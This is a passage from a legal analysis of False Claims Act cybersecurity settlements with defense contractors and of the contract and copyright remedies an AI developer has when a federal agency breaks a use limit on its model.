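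An invoice can be false even if the company did the work and charged the agreed price. In the cybersecurity cases, the government argues that a company implies it has met a contract's security requirements when it bills under that contract. The Supreme Court accepted this kind of argument, within limits, in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), a case about a Massachusetts clinic that had billed Medicaid for mental health treatment by staff who lacked the required qualifications.

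A company can violate the Act without planning a fraud. Fina and Suzor explain in *Federal AI Contracts and the New Era of False Claims Act Enforcement* that knowledge under the Act includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. A manager who miscounts the requirements has made an honest mistake, but one who posts a perfect score without checking anything may have been reckless. Baker Botts cites the Supreme Court's 2023 *SuperValu* decision, under which courts ask what the company believed when it submitted the claim. A contractor that thought it was breaking a rule cannot escape liability just because its lawyers later find an interpretation under which it complied.

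Materiality is often the hardest part to prove. Under *Escobar*, it depends on how the government would behave, or has behaved, when it knows about the violation. The Supreme Court called the standard "demanding", and an agency cannot meet it just by labeling a requirement material. If an agency knows that a company is violating a requirement and keeps paying in full, that is strong evidence that the requirement is not material. Baker Botts cites a 2018 case about rules on where products come from, in which the court found the violation immaterial because the government had kept buying after learning of it.

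Defense contractors could try the same argument about cybersecurity. The Pentagon has known since its inspector general's 2019 audit that suppliers were missing basic requirements, and it kept buying from the industry. But knowing that contractors generally fall short is different from knowing that a particular company's score is false. A contractor that posts a falsely high score also weakens its own argument, because it has hidden the fact that the Pentagon would need to know.

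A company found liable owes three times the government's losses, plus applicable penalties, according to the Justice Department. If poor security had reduced the value of a contract by $400,000, the company would owe $1.2 million plus a penalty for each false invoice. The loss is difficult to measure when nobody has stolen anything. Crowell's *Allegations of a Litany of Lyin* (2024) notes that Pennsylvania State University's settlement gave no figure for restitution, unlike nearly all the earlier ones under the initiative. The law firm thinks the lack of a known breach may have made it hard for the government to show actual damages.

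Companies that settle usually pay about twice the loss instead of three times. A company that reports itself may pay less. Shumaker's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement Reinforces Cybersecurity as a False Claims Act* puts the multiplier at about 1.5 for Aero Turbine, a California contractor that disclosed its own violations. At that rate, its $1.75 million settlement implies a loss of about $1.2 million, and it would have paid about $2.3 million at the usual multiplier.

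### How whistleblowers sue for the government

The Act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf, so the government does not have to find the fraud itself. This is known as a qui tam suit. The whistleblower files the complaint under seal, so the company and the public do not see it while the Justice Department investigates. The department can then take over the case, leave the whistleblower to pursue it alone, or ask the court to dismiss it.

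If the case succeeds, the whistleblower normally gets 15% to 25% of the money when the government takes over and 25% to 30% when it does not. Brian Markus, a former senior director of cybersecurity at the rocket engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne, litigated his own case and settled on the second day of trial, according to the Justice Department's *Aerojet Rocketdyne Agrees to Pay $9 Million*. He received $2.61 million, or 29% of the settlement. He alleged in his lawsuit that the company had promised him a budget of $10 million to $15 million to improve its security, according to The Record's *Rocket maker agrees to pay $9 million to settle allegations*.

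The Constitution may not allow whistleblowers to bring these suits, but the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, upheld them on September 1, 2026 in *Zafirov*, a health care case. It reversed a 2024 ruling by a federal judge in Florida that whistleblowers who sue for the United States are in effect federal officers, and that nobody had appointed them as the Constitution requires. The Eleventh Circuit held that whistleblowers are not officers because they do not occupy a "continuing" position. Four other appeals courts had already rejected similar challenges, according to Seyfarth's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of False Claims Act Qui Tam Provisions* (2026).

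The Florida judge still has to decide two other objections, as Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge but Leaves Open Questions* (2026) explains. They are based on the clause that vests executive power in the president and the clause that requires him to see that the laws are faithfully executed. In both, the challengers argue that a private person should not be able to enforce federal law without the president's control. An obvious answer is that the government can take over or dismiss a suit, but some judges may consider that power insufficient.

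Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA’s Qui Tam Provisions* notes that three Supreme Court justices have encouraged a challenge. Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* reports that cases are also pending in the Third and Fifth Circuits, and that the Justice Department has joined one to defend whistleblower suits. If the Supreme Court ended these suits, the government could still bring its own, but it would lose the source of most of its cybersecurity cases.

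### The settlements since 2022

The table lists eleven settlements, ten of them from Justice Department announcements. The newest, by the aerospace company ILC, comes from Starks (2026), *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government*. The years run from the start of the alleged conduct to the settlement, except where the table gives another starting point.

| Company and date of settlement | Alleged falsehood | Who exposed it | Years to settlement | Amount |
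|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne, 2022 | Misstated its compliance with security requirements | Former senior director of cybersecurity | 7, from the lawsuit | $9 million |
| Penn State, October 2024 | Gave false dates for fixing known gaps | Former chief information officer of its research laboratory | 6 | $1.25 million |
| MORSECORP, March 2025 | Posted a score of 104 and did not correct it | Head of security | 7 | $4.6 million |
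| Raytheon and Nightwing, May 2025 | Billed for work on a system without a security plan | Former director of engineering | 10 | $8.4 million |
| Illumina, July 2025 | Said its products met security standards | Former director of platform management | 9 | $9.8 million |
| Aero Turbine and its owner, July 2025 | Billed without required controls | The companies themselves | 7.5 | $1.75 million |
| Georgia Tech Research Corporation, September 2025 | Posted a score of 98 for a "fictitious" system | Two former members of the cybersecurity team | 5, from the score | $875,000 |
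| Swiss Automation, December 2025 | Caused false claims by failing to protect drawings | Former quality-control manager | 3, from the lawsuit | $421,234 |
| LOGZONE (Alabama), June 2026 | Posted a score of 110 | Pentagon assessors | 5 | $507,144 |
| Honeywell Aerospace, September 2026 | Billed while one network missed requirements | Former employee | 6 | $2.04 million |
| ILC, November 2026 | Billed without required cloud safeguards and security plans | Former director of cybersecurity | 8 | $13 million |

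Whistleblowers started nine of the eleven cases, and only the Alabama case began with a government inspection. At least five of the whistleblower cases came from people who had worked in cybersecurity or run information systems, so they knew both what the contract required and what the company had done. Whistleblowers also had a financial reason to come forward. The former cybersecurity director at ILC will receive $2.35 million, and the former employee in the Justice Department's *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M* (2026) gets $375,823.

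The falsehoods varied more than the table shows. Penn State had admitted to the Pentagon that it was missing some controls. In *The Pennsylvania State University Agrees to Pay $1.25M*, the Justice Department alleged that the university lied about when it would add them and did not follow through on its plans. A contractor can therefore get into trouble for making a promise it does not mean to keep.

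According to the Justice Department's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000*, Georgia Tech gave the Pentagon a cybersecurity score for the whole campus, although it had no campus-wide computer system. The government alleged that the laboratory at the center of the case, which did sensitive research on cyber defense, did not run antivirus software on its computers until December 2021. The case was the first that the government itself litigated under the 2021 initiative.

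In the Raytheon case, the government's complaint concerned one internal development system, but the company had used it on 29 defense contracts and subcontracts. Such a liability can last for years. According to the Justice Department's *Raytheon Companies and Nightwing Group to Pay $8.4M*, Nightwing acquired part of the business in 2024, three years after the alleged conduct ended, and still had to join the settlement.

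Ingersoll Rand bought the ILC Dover business in June 2024 and says the company was in compliance by October, Starks reports. If so, Ingersoll Rand took four months to fix problems that ILC had allegedly neglected for six years. This suggests that ILC could have complied much earlier, although Ingersoll Rand may have had more money and staff.

Most of the companies that settled did not admit liability, and no court ruled on whether their alleged violations were material under *Escobar*. A company may settle even a weak case against it to avoid the cost of a trial and the risk of triple damages. The allegations are more reliable where the government published an assessment, as it did for the Alabama contractor, or where the company admitted the facts.

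### MORSECORP's score of 104

The case against MORSECORP, a software company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, is the best documented because the company admitted the main facts. Its contracts with the Army and the Air Force required it to implement all the security controls in NIST SP 800-171. In January 2021 it reported a score of 104 out of 110 for its implementation of those controls.

In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its score was actually −142, not 104. The lower score implies deductions of 252 points, about four-fifths of the 313 a company can lose, instead of six. Disagreements over a few borderline requirements can't easily explain an error that large.

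The Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million* and Foley (2025) give the dates of what followed:

- January 2023: Kevin Berich, the company's head of security, sued MORSECORP and its chief executive under the Act.
- March 2023: The government served the company with a subpoena about its cybersecurity.
- June 2023: MORSECORP corrected its score, eleven months after the consultant's warning.
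- March 2025: The Justice Department announced the settlement, which gave Berich $851,000.

The consultant's warning made the government's case much stronger. Until July 2022, MORSECORP could perhaps have said it believed its score was accurate. After that, it knew the score was wrong and left it in the Pentagon's database, where contracting officers could rely on it. Crowell's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) describes this as the first settlement based on a contractor's failure to reassess its score and update it promptly.

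MORSECORP also admitted to using an outside company to host its email without making sure the host met the Pentagon's security requirements. From 2018 until January 2021, it worked under the contracts without a complete written security plan for each of its systems. It posted its score of 104 that same January.

The Alabama contractor, LOGZONE, had an even larger gap. Shumaker reports that it gave itself a perfect score of 110 in October 2021. In February 2024, the Pentagon's assessors gave it −170, 280 points lower. The Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144* treats the missing controls as serious enough to allow significant theft of sensitive information.

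These two cases compare a company's own score with an outsider's, which the Pentagon's audits do not do. They are weak evidence about the average contractor, because the Justice Department tends to pursue the worst cases. But they show how wrong a self-reported score can be without anyone at the Pentagon noticing, as when LOGZONE's perfect score stood for more than two years.

### The yearly chance of a penalty

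Whether the Act deters false promises depends partly on how often the government catches a contractor that makes them. A rough estimate of the yearly chance that a non-compliant contractor pays a settlement is:

chance = settlements per year ÷ (contractors covered × share that would fail an inspection)

The Justice Department reached nine cybersecurity settlements in fiscal year 2025, worth more than $52 million, according to Shumaker. At least five concerned defense contractors' duties under NIST SP 800-171 or the 7012 clause: Penn State, MORSECORP, Raytheon, Aero Turbine and Georgia Tech. The table lists three such settlements for 2026. A reasonable range is therefore three to nine settlements a year, with five as the middle estimate.

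The best available figure for the number of contractors is the 78,085 companies that the Pentagon expected to need an outside assessment under CMMC. The share that would fail is much less certain. In the 2022 survey that Schoemaker cited, only 13% of suppliers met the minimum requirements, so 87% would have failed. The middle and low shares below, 50% and 25%, are assumptions in case the survey was too pessimistic.

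| Estimate | Settlements a year | Share that fail | Non-compliant contractors | Chance of a settlement in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3 | 87% | 67,934 | 0.004%, or 1 in 23,000 |
| Middle | 5 | 50% | 39,043 | 0.013%, or 1 in 7,800 |
| High | 9 | 25% | 19,521 | 0.046%, or 1 in 2,200 |

Under the middle estimate, a contractor that stayed out of compliance for seven years would have less than a 0.1% chance of paying a settlement for it.

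The estimate has several weaknesses, most of which make the risk look too small. Announced settlements do not include cases that are still under seal. Baker Botts notes that whistleblowers filed 1,297 suits under the Act in fiscal year 2025. These covered every kind of fraud, but some may have concerned cybersecurity. If there were ten times as many cases as settlements, and all of them eventually led to a payment, the middle estimate would rise to 1 in 780.

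The estimate also counts every contractor that would fail an inspection, but the Act punishes only those that know they have made a false claim. If one in ten non-compliant contractors knew, the risk for those contractors would again be about 1 in 780. The risk also varies by company. Raytheon has many more contracts, and many more employees who might sue, than a shop with a dozen workers.

Some errors instead make the estimated chance too high. The high estimate uses all nine settlements from fiscal year 2025, including Illumina's, which was about the security of its products. The count of 78,085 companies may also leave out some contractors that have to follow the 110 requirements but could have assessed themselves under CMMC. Adding them would lower the estimate further.

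The number of cases could also grow. Government contracts lawyers told Starks that a coming overhaul of the rules may expose more companies to the Act. CMMC now requires companies to sign yearly affirmations, which prosecutors can compare with the facts. This should make it harder for executives to say they did not know.

Even allowing for all this, the expected penalty is small. The median settlement in the table is about $2 million. Multiplying that by the middle estimate of the risk gives an expected penalty of roughly $260 a year for a non-compliant contractor. Using the high estimate of the risk and the average payment in fiscal year 2025 gives about $2,700. The Pentagon estimates that even a self-assessment costs more than five times that.

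Few executives make decisions on this basis alone. A company under investigation also has to pay its lawyers, may lose contracts, and risks its reputation, and a $4.6 million settlement could ruin a small firm. Still, the low chance of having to pay a penalty helps explain why contractors kept posting false scores even though the law already provided for triple damages.

### Why the Act does not help a developer against an agency

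The Act has these powers because it protects the government's own money, which is lost when a contractor bills for security it did not provide. An agency that breaks a developer's use limit causes no such loss. The agency is the customer, and it does not send the developer a claim for payment. The Act also does not allow anyone to sue the federal government.

A developer therefore could not use the Act if a Pentagon office breached their contract by using the developer's model to list the people at a protest, even if the office had knowingly given a false assurance that it would never do so. A contractor that lied to the government in the same way could have to pay millions of dollars under the Act.

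The developer also could not rely on whistleblowers, who exposed most of the cybersecurity violations. Berich received $851,000 after taking what he knew about MORSECORP to the government. An analyst who saw the office make the list could not sue on the developer's behalf and take 20% of the recovery, because the Act doesn't allow this and there would be no federal money to recover. The analyst might also lose a security clearance for telling the developer.

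A whistleblower might try to sue a prime contractor that helped the agency break the limit. The whistleblower would argue that the contractor charged the government for a use of the model that the contractor had no right to sell. The suit would probably fail if the agency knew about the limit and wanted the work anyway, since its willingness to pay would be strong evidence that the limit was not material. The Justice Department could also seek to dismiss the suit.

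### When the Act can be used against AI sellers

AI sellers face the same risk as other contractors. A developer may be submitting false claims if it tells an agency that a filter blocks certain requests, knows that it has switched the filter off, and keeps billing. The same is true of a prime contractor that removes the developer's filter to make its product faster but tells the agency that the filter is still running.

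The closest precedent is the case against Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines. According to the Justice Department's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*, the company sold federal agencies machines with vulnerable software while falsely claiming that the software met recognized security standards. Most of the other cases concerned the networks companies used for their work, but this one concerned the safety of the product itself, which is also what an AI developer describes when it advertises its safeguards.

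A developer can be liable without a government contract of its own. Swiss Automation, an Illinois machining company, made parts for prime defense contractors and kept drawings of them. The Justice Department's *Illinois Precision Machining Company Agrees to Pay $421,234* describes the government's allegation that the company's poor security caused false claims. A developer could face the same accusation if, for example, it gave Palantir a false statement about Claude's safeguards and Palantir relied on that statement in billing the Pentagon. Baker Botts expects whistleblowers to sue the company that holds the contract instead of the one that controls the technology, and the case against the contract holder is probably easier to bring.

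Cases about a model's performance would be harder. Fina and Suzor, who work at the law firm Miller Shah, expect most suits against AI contractors to involve exaggerated claims of accuracy, hidden bias or poor data security. They identify several problems for whistleblowers. A developer may not know why its model gave a wrong answer, and the model may have changed by the time of the lawsuit. An agency that knowingly bought unreliable technology will find it hard to argue that every error was material. If an official acted on the model's advice, the developer can blame the official.

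These problems matter less for promises about safeguards. An investigator can check a system's logs to see whether a filter was on, while experts may argue for years about whether a model is "accurate". The engineers who maintain the filter would also know whether it was on, much as the security staff did at MORSECORP and ILC. A developer's specific promise about a safeguard may therefore be easier to enforce than its general claims about quality, provided the agency cares whether the safeguard works.

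Developers could also face liability for having too many safeguards. GSA's March 2026 draft of its AI clause created this risk by banning refusals. The White House budget office had declared compliance with its AI rules "material to contract eligibility and payment". Baker Botts thinks the office chose these words to meet the test in *Escobar*. A developer that accepted the clause but kept a filter against mass surveillance might have made a false claim with every invoice, and any employee who knew about the filter could have sued.

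That risk fell when GSA dropped the ban on refusals. Calling the remaining rules "material" does not make them so, because under *Escobar* courts look at what the agency does when it learns of a violation.

Of the remaining rules, those on political neutrality may endanger developers most, because the government can more easily describe a safeguard as ideological than as a failure to answer factual requests. Law360's *DOJ's Deloitte, Lockheed DEI Deals Stress Whistleblower Role* reports that the Justice Department settled with Deloitte and Lockheed over their diversity practices in cases that private whistleblowers started. An employee who considered an AI company's restrictions political could try to start a similar case.

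A developer's best protection is to tell the agency about its use restrictions before signing the contract. If the contract includes a limit, or the agency has accepted a license that does, the developer does not imply that the limit is absent by billing the agency. An agency that knew about a filter enforcing the limit and kept paying would also have trouble proving that the filter was material. A developer that promised "any lawful use" but secretly kept a filter to enforce a limit the government had refused to accept would have neither defense and could owe the government triple damages.

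## What a developer can claim in court when an agency breaks a limit

A developer cannot use the False Claims Act against an agency, so it has to rely on contract and copyright law. It can sue the government under either, but usually only for money, and a broken use limit may not cause a loss that a court can measure.

Suppose a contract plainly bars domestic surveillance, a Pentagon office uses the model to list the people at a protest, and the developer finds the requests in its logs. The developer wants a court to rule that the office broke the contract and order it to stop.

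### The claim under a FAR contract

The Contract Disputes Act sets the procedure for ordinary federal contracts. McDowell (2022) explains in *Within the Orbit of the Court of Federal Claims* that the developer first submits a formal claim to the contracting officer and asks for a final decision. If the officer rejects the claim, the developer can appeal to a board of contract appeals or sue in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears money claims against the United States. Both decide the claim afresh, without deferring to the officer's decision. The losing side can then appeal to the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for these cases.

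The developer has 90 days to appeal the contracting officer's decision to the board, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The Forum You Chose Yesterday May Control the Claim You File Tomorrow* (2026), or one year to sue in the court, according to Dorsey & Whitney's *Contract and Grant Terminations* (2025). If it misses both deadlines, the decision stands. An earlier dispute can also affect whether the board or the court hears the claim. In a 2026 case that Inside Government Contracts describes, the court sent a contractor's claim to the board because the board already had another appeal over the same contract.

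The developer has to keep supplying the model while the dispute is pending. The standard disputes clause, which Trope quotes, also requires it to "comply with any decision of the Contracting Officer". An officer who decides that the contract allowed the protest list can therefore hold the developer to that reading until a judge overturns the decision.

This duty may have a gap, because the clause covers only disputes "arising under the contract". In procurement law, those are disputes for which another clause provides the relief, such as a price adjustment. A claim that the government broke its promise usually only "relates to" the contract. The developer could argue that the duty does not apply and that a serious breach excuses it from further work. But the FAR has an alternate clause that covers both kinds of dispute. A developer that stopped work and then lost the argument would also be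 in default itself.

The developer also has to be careful about how much money it demands, because the False Claims Act covers its claim against the government. Daewoo, a Korean construction company, claimed $64 million over a road project in Palau. The courts found most of the claim fraudulent and ordered Daewoo to pay the government more than $50 million. An honest estimate is not fraud, but a developer would need good support for its figure, since nobody knows how to calculate damages for this kind of breach.

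A developer that sells through a reseller may be able to use this procedure too. Hogan Lovells' *Tech company that sells indirectly to government may proceed with breach claims* reports that the Federal Circuit revived a claim by the software company Avue that the government had broken Avue's user license. Avue had sold through Carahsoft, the reseller that also posts Anthropic's federal terms. The court decided only that Avue had alleged enough to get a hearing, and did not decide whether Avue had a contract with the government.

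### The claim under an other transaction agreement

The Contract Disputes Act does not cover other transaction agreements, such as the Pentagon's July 2025 deals. If a developer did not negotiate its own dispute procedure, it first has to work out which court can hear the case.

McDowell concludes by elimination that a developer would bring its claim in the Court of Federal Claims, which can hear claims on "any express or implied contract with the United States" under the Tucker Act. Federal district courts can hear contract claims against the government only up to $10,000, and the boards can take these disputes only if both sides agree.

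The Tucker Act does not itself entitle anyone to money, so the developer has to show that its agreement does. Judges normally presume that a broken contract entitles the injured party to damages, but they have not applied this presumption to some grants and cost-sharing agreements. McDowell thinks it should apply to other transaction agreements, because the government gets something of value in return for its promises. Pentagon guidance also accepts that the court can hear claims under these agreements. The guidance helps the developer but doesn't settle the question, because the Pentagon cannot give a court authority that Congress withheld. McDowell wants Congress to require a clause that expressly provides for damages.

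The main precedent is a dispute between NASA and Spectre, a company that made pressure sensors using NASA patents. Morrison Foerster's *Court of Federal Claims Asserts Jurisdiction Over OTA Claim* (2017) describes a decision in the case as the first ruling that damages were available for breach of an other transaction agreement. But neither side had questioned the court's authority to hear the case, so the judge assumed it. Spectre sought $47 million, mostly for lost profits, and lost in August 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *Other Transactions vs. Procurement Contracts* (2025). Spectre appealed, but the Federal Circuit's *Spectre Corp. v. United States* (2025) records that the two sides agreed to end the appeal that December. The appeals court therefore never considered whether the Court of Federal Claims had authority to hear the case.

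A judge of the Court of Federal Claims has since called that court the "de facto forum" for protests over who wins these agreements. The ruling does not cover claims that the government broke such an agreement.

A developer suing over a use limit also faces the problem that the promise is not about money. In *Higbie v. United States* (2015), a State Department employee sued, alleging that the government had broken a promise to keep a mediation confidential. The Federal Circuit threw out the case because nothing in the mediation agreement suggested that a breach would lead to damages. A developer could answer that its agreement, unlike the mediation agreement, is a commercial deal, but it would be safer with a clause expressly entitling it to damages if the agency breaches the use limit.

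### Money instead of an order to stop

Nobody can sue the United States without its consent, and Congress has consented mainly to suits for money when the government breaks a contract. Dorsey & Whitney notes that the Court of Federal Claims has no general power to issue injunctions. Even if the judge found that the protest list breached the contract, the court could not normally order the office to delete it or stop making more.

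Federal district courts can issue injunctions, but they generally refuse to hear contract disputes with the government. In *United Aeronautical Corp. v. USAF* (2023), two companies accused the Air Force of misusing their data on an airborne firefighting system. They based their case on procurement regulations and the Trade Secrets Act, not on breach of contract. The Ninth Circuit still upheld the dismissal, with one judge dissenting, because it considered the case a contract dispute that belonged in the Court of Federal Claims. Anthropic could go to a district court because it was challenging the government's retaliation, not enforcing a contract.

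Under a FAR contract, a developer can ask for a ruling on what the contract means, as well as for money. In *Alliant Techsystems v. United States* (1999), the Federal Circuit said that judges should consider whether the dispute is still live and whether damages would be adequate when deciding whether to give such a ruling. A dispute over a use limit seems well suited to one because damages work so badly. The ruling would not order the office to do anything, but Pentagon lawyers would find it hard to approve another list after a judge had said that the contract forbade it. The developer also would not have to prove a loss. This option comes from the Contract Disputes Act, so a developer with an other transaction agreement probably does not have it.

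Copyright law gives a software company a much stronger remedy against a private infringer, because a court can order the infringer to stop. If the government infringes, however, a federal statute, section 1498, allows the company only to sue for "reasonable and entire compensation" in the Court of Federal Claims, so it cannot stop the government from using the software. The Federal Circuit has compared the infringement to the government taking a compulsory license. The statute also protects contractors that infringe with the government's authorization, so a developer could not avoid it by suing the prime contractor.

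### Bitmanagement v. United States

The best test of a software seller's limits on government use is a dispute over a program that displayed naval bases in three dimensions. Bitmanagement, a small German company, sold the Navy 119 licenses through a reseller between 2006 and 2012, for $36,480 in total. According to the Federal Circuit's *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States* (2021), the Navy then planned to install the program across its network, and the two sides agreed that a tracking program called Flexera would limit the number of simultaneous users.

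The Navy began installing the program in July 2013 and eventually put it on more than 429,000 computers. But Flexera did not track the part of the program that ran in a web browser, so it did not enforce the limit. The Navy bought no more licenses, and Bitmanagement sued in July 2016.

Bitmanagement lost at trial because the judge found that its emails and conduct had given the Navy an implied license to make the copies. The Federal Circuit accepted this in 2021 but ruled that the license depended on the use of Flexera, so the Navy had infringed the copyright by copying without it. If using Flexera had been an ordinary promise, Bitmanagement could have sued only for breach of contract. Courts presume that a license term is an ordinary promise unless the parties clearly made it a condition of the license. A developer that wants a copyright claim should therefore write that the license covers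 only permitted uses, instead of just having the agency promise to avoid the others.

Bitmanagement then asked for $200 for each of 429,567 copies, or $85,913,400. The Court of Federal Claims instead estimated what the two sides would have agreed on if they had negotiated a license in 2013. It decided that the Navy would have bought 597 licenses for individual users and 100 floating licenses, which any user can share:

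(597 × $200) + (100 × $350) = $154,400

The award was about 36 cents a copy, or 0.18% of what Bitmanagement wanted. The company appealed again and lost on January 7, 2025, eight and a half years after suing.

In *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States* (2025), the Federal Circuit explained that damages should compensate the owner's loss, regardless of what the government gained. The amount Bitmanagement demanded was never realistic, because the company was selling only a few licenses a year and its revenue was falling by about half annually. Crowell & Moring's *4 Lessons for Contractors from the Bitmanagement Saga* adds that the agreement did not set a price per copy. The Navy had usage logs for only two of the three years, so the trial judge used the higher of the two yearly figures for the missing year.

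### The 4DD case and self-policing

In a more recent case, the software company 4DD was in a position like that of a developer that cannot see how the Pentagon uses its model. In 2013 the government licensed 4DD's TETRA, a program for connecting medical records, for 64 processor cores and 50 users. TETRA could detect unauthorized copying, but this feature posed a security risk on government networks, so the government had to monitor its own compliance.

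According to the Federal Circuit's *4DD Holdings, LLC v. United States* (2026), the lead contractor made thousands of unauthorized copies of 4DD's software. When 4DD complained, the government agreed that it had exceeded the license by 168 cores and paid about $1.7 million. During those talks, an official ordered the deletion of copies at a test center that the government had not acknowledged. The Court of Federal Claims later found that the excess was 290,334 cores, about 1,700 times the number in the settlement. It also imposed about $1.1 million in sanctions for the destroyed evidence.

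4DD wanted more than $5 billion, and the trial court awarded it $12.7 million. In July 2026 the Federal Circuit threw out the award because the trial judge had factored the government's later abandonment of TETRA into the value of the license. Wiley's *Federal Circuit Vacates $12.7M Software Infringement Award Against Government* (2026) says the correction could meaningfully increase the award. The appeals court also rejected $150,000 that the judge had based on the penalty for willful infringement, because section 1498 does not allow punitive damages. 4DD then asked for a rehearing, according to Mealey's *Software Makers* (2026).

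The case shows how unreliable a government's count of its own violations can be. It also gives sellers some hope, because the court found out about the deletion and punished it. But 4DD noticed early that the government was exceeding its license, and a developer that can't see how its model is used might never notice.

### Why a forbidden purpose is harder to price

Bitmanagement and 4DD both sold licenses by number, so a judge could start with the price of a license and decide how many to charge for. An agency that breaks a use limit might already have paid for all of its use. If the protest list took 500 requests, the office paid the usual fee for all 500.

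Contract damages are supposed to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. If the agency had kept to the limit, it would have made fewer requests and might have paid the developer slightly less. On a simple calculation, the developer's loss is therefore zero or negative.

A copyright claim avoids this calculation but may fail for another reason. Copyright gives its owner control over copying and a few other acts, but not over every use of a work. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a case about software that played World of Warcraft automatically, the Ninth Circuit held that breaking a license condition infringes copyright only if the condition concerns one of those acts. The Federal Circuit does not have to follow that decision, but if it did, an office that broke a limit by sending prompts to a model on the developer's cloud would probably not infringe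 the developer's copyright.

An office that ran its own copy of a model would be more exposed to a copyright claim, because running software copies it into memory. But the trial judge in the 4DD case valued such copies at $0. Courts also have not settled whether copyright protects a model's weights, which come from automated training.

Even if a copyright claim succeeded, the judge would have to set compensation by imagining a negotiation over permission to make the list. Anthropic would say it would not have sold this permission at any price, and it could point to the Pentagon business it lost by refusing. But the method assumes that both sides want a deal. Judges can also consider competing products, and in the 4DD case the Federal Circuit approved a comparison with a cheaper program that could do only some of the same work. If another developer offers "any lawful use" at no extra charge,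 the government can argue that permission is worth almost nothing. A developer that proves infringement but no loss can ask for the minimum statutory damages, which start at $750.

A better argument would be that the breach drove away other customers. This is plausible because, as Tillipman recounts, OpenAI's Pentagon deal led to a user boycott that helped make Claude the most popular app in Apple's store. The developer would still have to show that the breach caused the loss and that both sides could have foreseen it. The government would blame the loss on publicity from the lawsuit, or say that those customers objected to any military work.

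### Secret evidence

If the surveillance is classified, a court may dismiss the developer's claim before considering damages. In *Totten v. United States* (1876), an extreme case, the estate of William Lloyd sued for money that President Lincoln had allegedly promised him for spying on the Confederacy. The Supreme Court refused to hear the claim because the existence of such a contract was itself a secret.

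*Totten* would probably not stop a suit over a deal the Pentagon had announced in a press release. It could be a serious obstacle if the developer had agreed to a secret supplement for one intelligence office and needed to prove its terms.

*General Dynamics v. United States* (2011) is a greater threat to developers because it involved a publicly known contract. The Navy had hired General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas to build the A-12, a carrier-based stealth aircraft. It ended the contract in 1991, blaming the companies for delays. They replied that the government had withheld what it knew about stealth technology. The government said a court could not examine this defense without exposing military secrets.

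The Supreme Court left both sides where they were when the lawsuit began. The companies could not recover the $1.2 billion they sought, and the government could not recover about $1.35 billion it had already paid them. The parties settled in 2014, 23 years after the Navy ended the contract.

This rule favors whichever side already has what it wants. If the Pentagon said that it had a valid defense but could not reveal it, and the court left things as they were, the office would keep its list and the developer would get nothing. The rule would help the developer only if the developer held money that the government wanted back, such as an advance payment.

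A case can sometimes proceed even when the government claims that evidence is secret. Judges can review classified documents in private, and lawyers with clearances can argue over them. A court must accept the government's secrecy claim before it excludes evidence, and it can let the case continue if the remaining evidence is enough. For example, the developer's logs might show what the agency did without revealing why. But the agency's reasons may be what is in dispute, especially under a clause that bans only "intentional" surveillance.

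### The government's defense that it acted as sovereign

The government might also argue that it acted as a lawmaker, not as a customer. In *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), a buyer of surplus silk sued the government for failing to ship it on time. A government ban on shipping silk by rail had caused the delay. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because the ban was a "public and general" act that applied to everyone, so the government did not have to pay for its effect on one contract.

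The sovereign acts defense gives the government limited protection when an agency breaks a use limit. It covers only general acts, and an order to one office to track protesters is not one. A new law allowing such tracking would be a general act, but the office could still obey it without using the developer's model. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court made the government pay for breaking promises to savings banks after Congress had changed the banking rules. Several justices noted that even a general act excuses the government only if it makes the promise impossible to keep.

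The government could also argue that an agency cannot give up its intelligence powers by contract except in unmistakable terms. A developer's best answer would be that the limit leaves those powers intact, because the agency can still do the work with another tool. This is also a reason to write the limit as a restriction on the product.

### Whether a late remedy can still deter

Tillipman argues that a contractor's remedies "generally arrive too late to matter". The office can use the list the same afternoon, while 4DD sued in August 2015 and still had no final award eleven years later.

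The prospect of a remedy can deter an agency from breaking a limit, even if the remedy would come too late to undo the breach. A contract could set a fixed payment for each violation, so the developer would not have to prove its loss. It could also let the developer end the deal. Tillipman said in Washington Technology that writing existing law into a contract can add remedies. For example, OpenAI generally could not sue over a violation of other people's Fourth Amendment rights, but it could claim that the same conduct broke its agreement.

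A fixed payment for each violation would have to be a reasonable estimate of the harm, because courts do not enforce penalties in contracts. It also might not deter the agency much. If the payment were $5 million and the developer discovered and proved one violation in 20, the expected cost would be $250,000 per violation, which is small for a military operation.

The office that broke the limit might not pay the judgment itself. Judgments against the United States are usually paid from a permanent Treasury fund. An agency has to repay that fund after losing under the Contract Disputes Act, but generally not after losing a copyright case or a claim under an other transaction agreement.

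Publicity may worry officials more than the money. A lawsuit in the Court of Federal Claims is normally public unless the judge seals it, and members of Congress could ask about the protest list long before the court rules. Even a private claim to the contracting officer forces the agency to decide whether to defend its reading of the limit in writing. An official who expects this has a reason to ask a lawyer before ordering the list, and a clear ban makes it easier for the lawyer to refuse approval. Officials who expect their work to stay secret have much less reason to worry about a claim.

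## Cutting off a government customer

A developer that catches an agency breaking a use limit does not have to go to court if it can stop supplying the model. OpenAI relies on this remedy in publicly defending its Pentagon deal. It wrote that it "could terminate" the agreement, "as with any contract", if the government violated the terms, and added that it did not expect a violation.

When one company seriously breaches a contract with another, the other can generally stop performing and end the contract. In federal contracts, the standard FAR clauses let the government end a contract for its own convenience or because the contractor has defaulted, but they give the contractor no matching right. A developer that ends the contract anyway may have to pay the extra cost of a replacement if a judge finds that the government's breach did not justify doing so.

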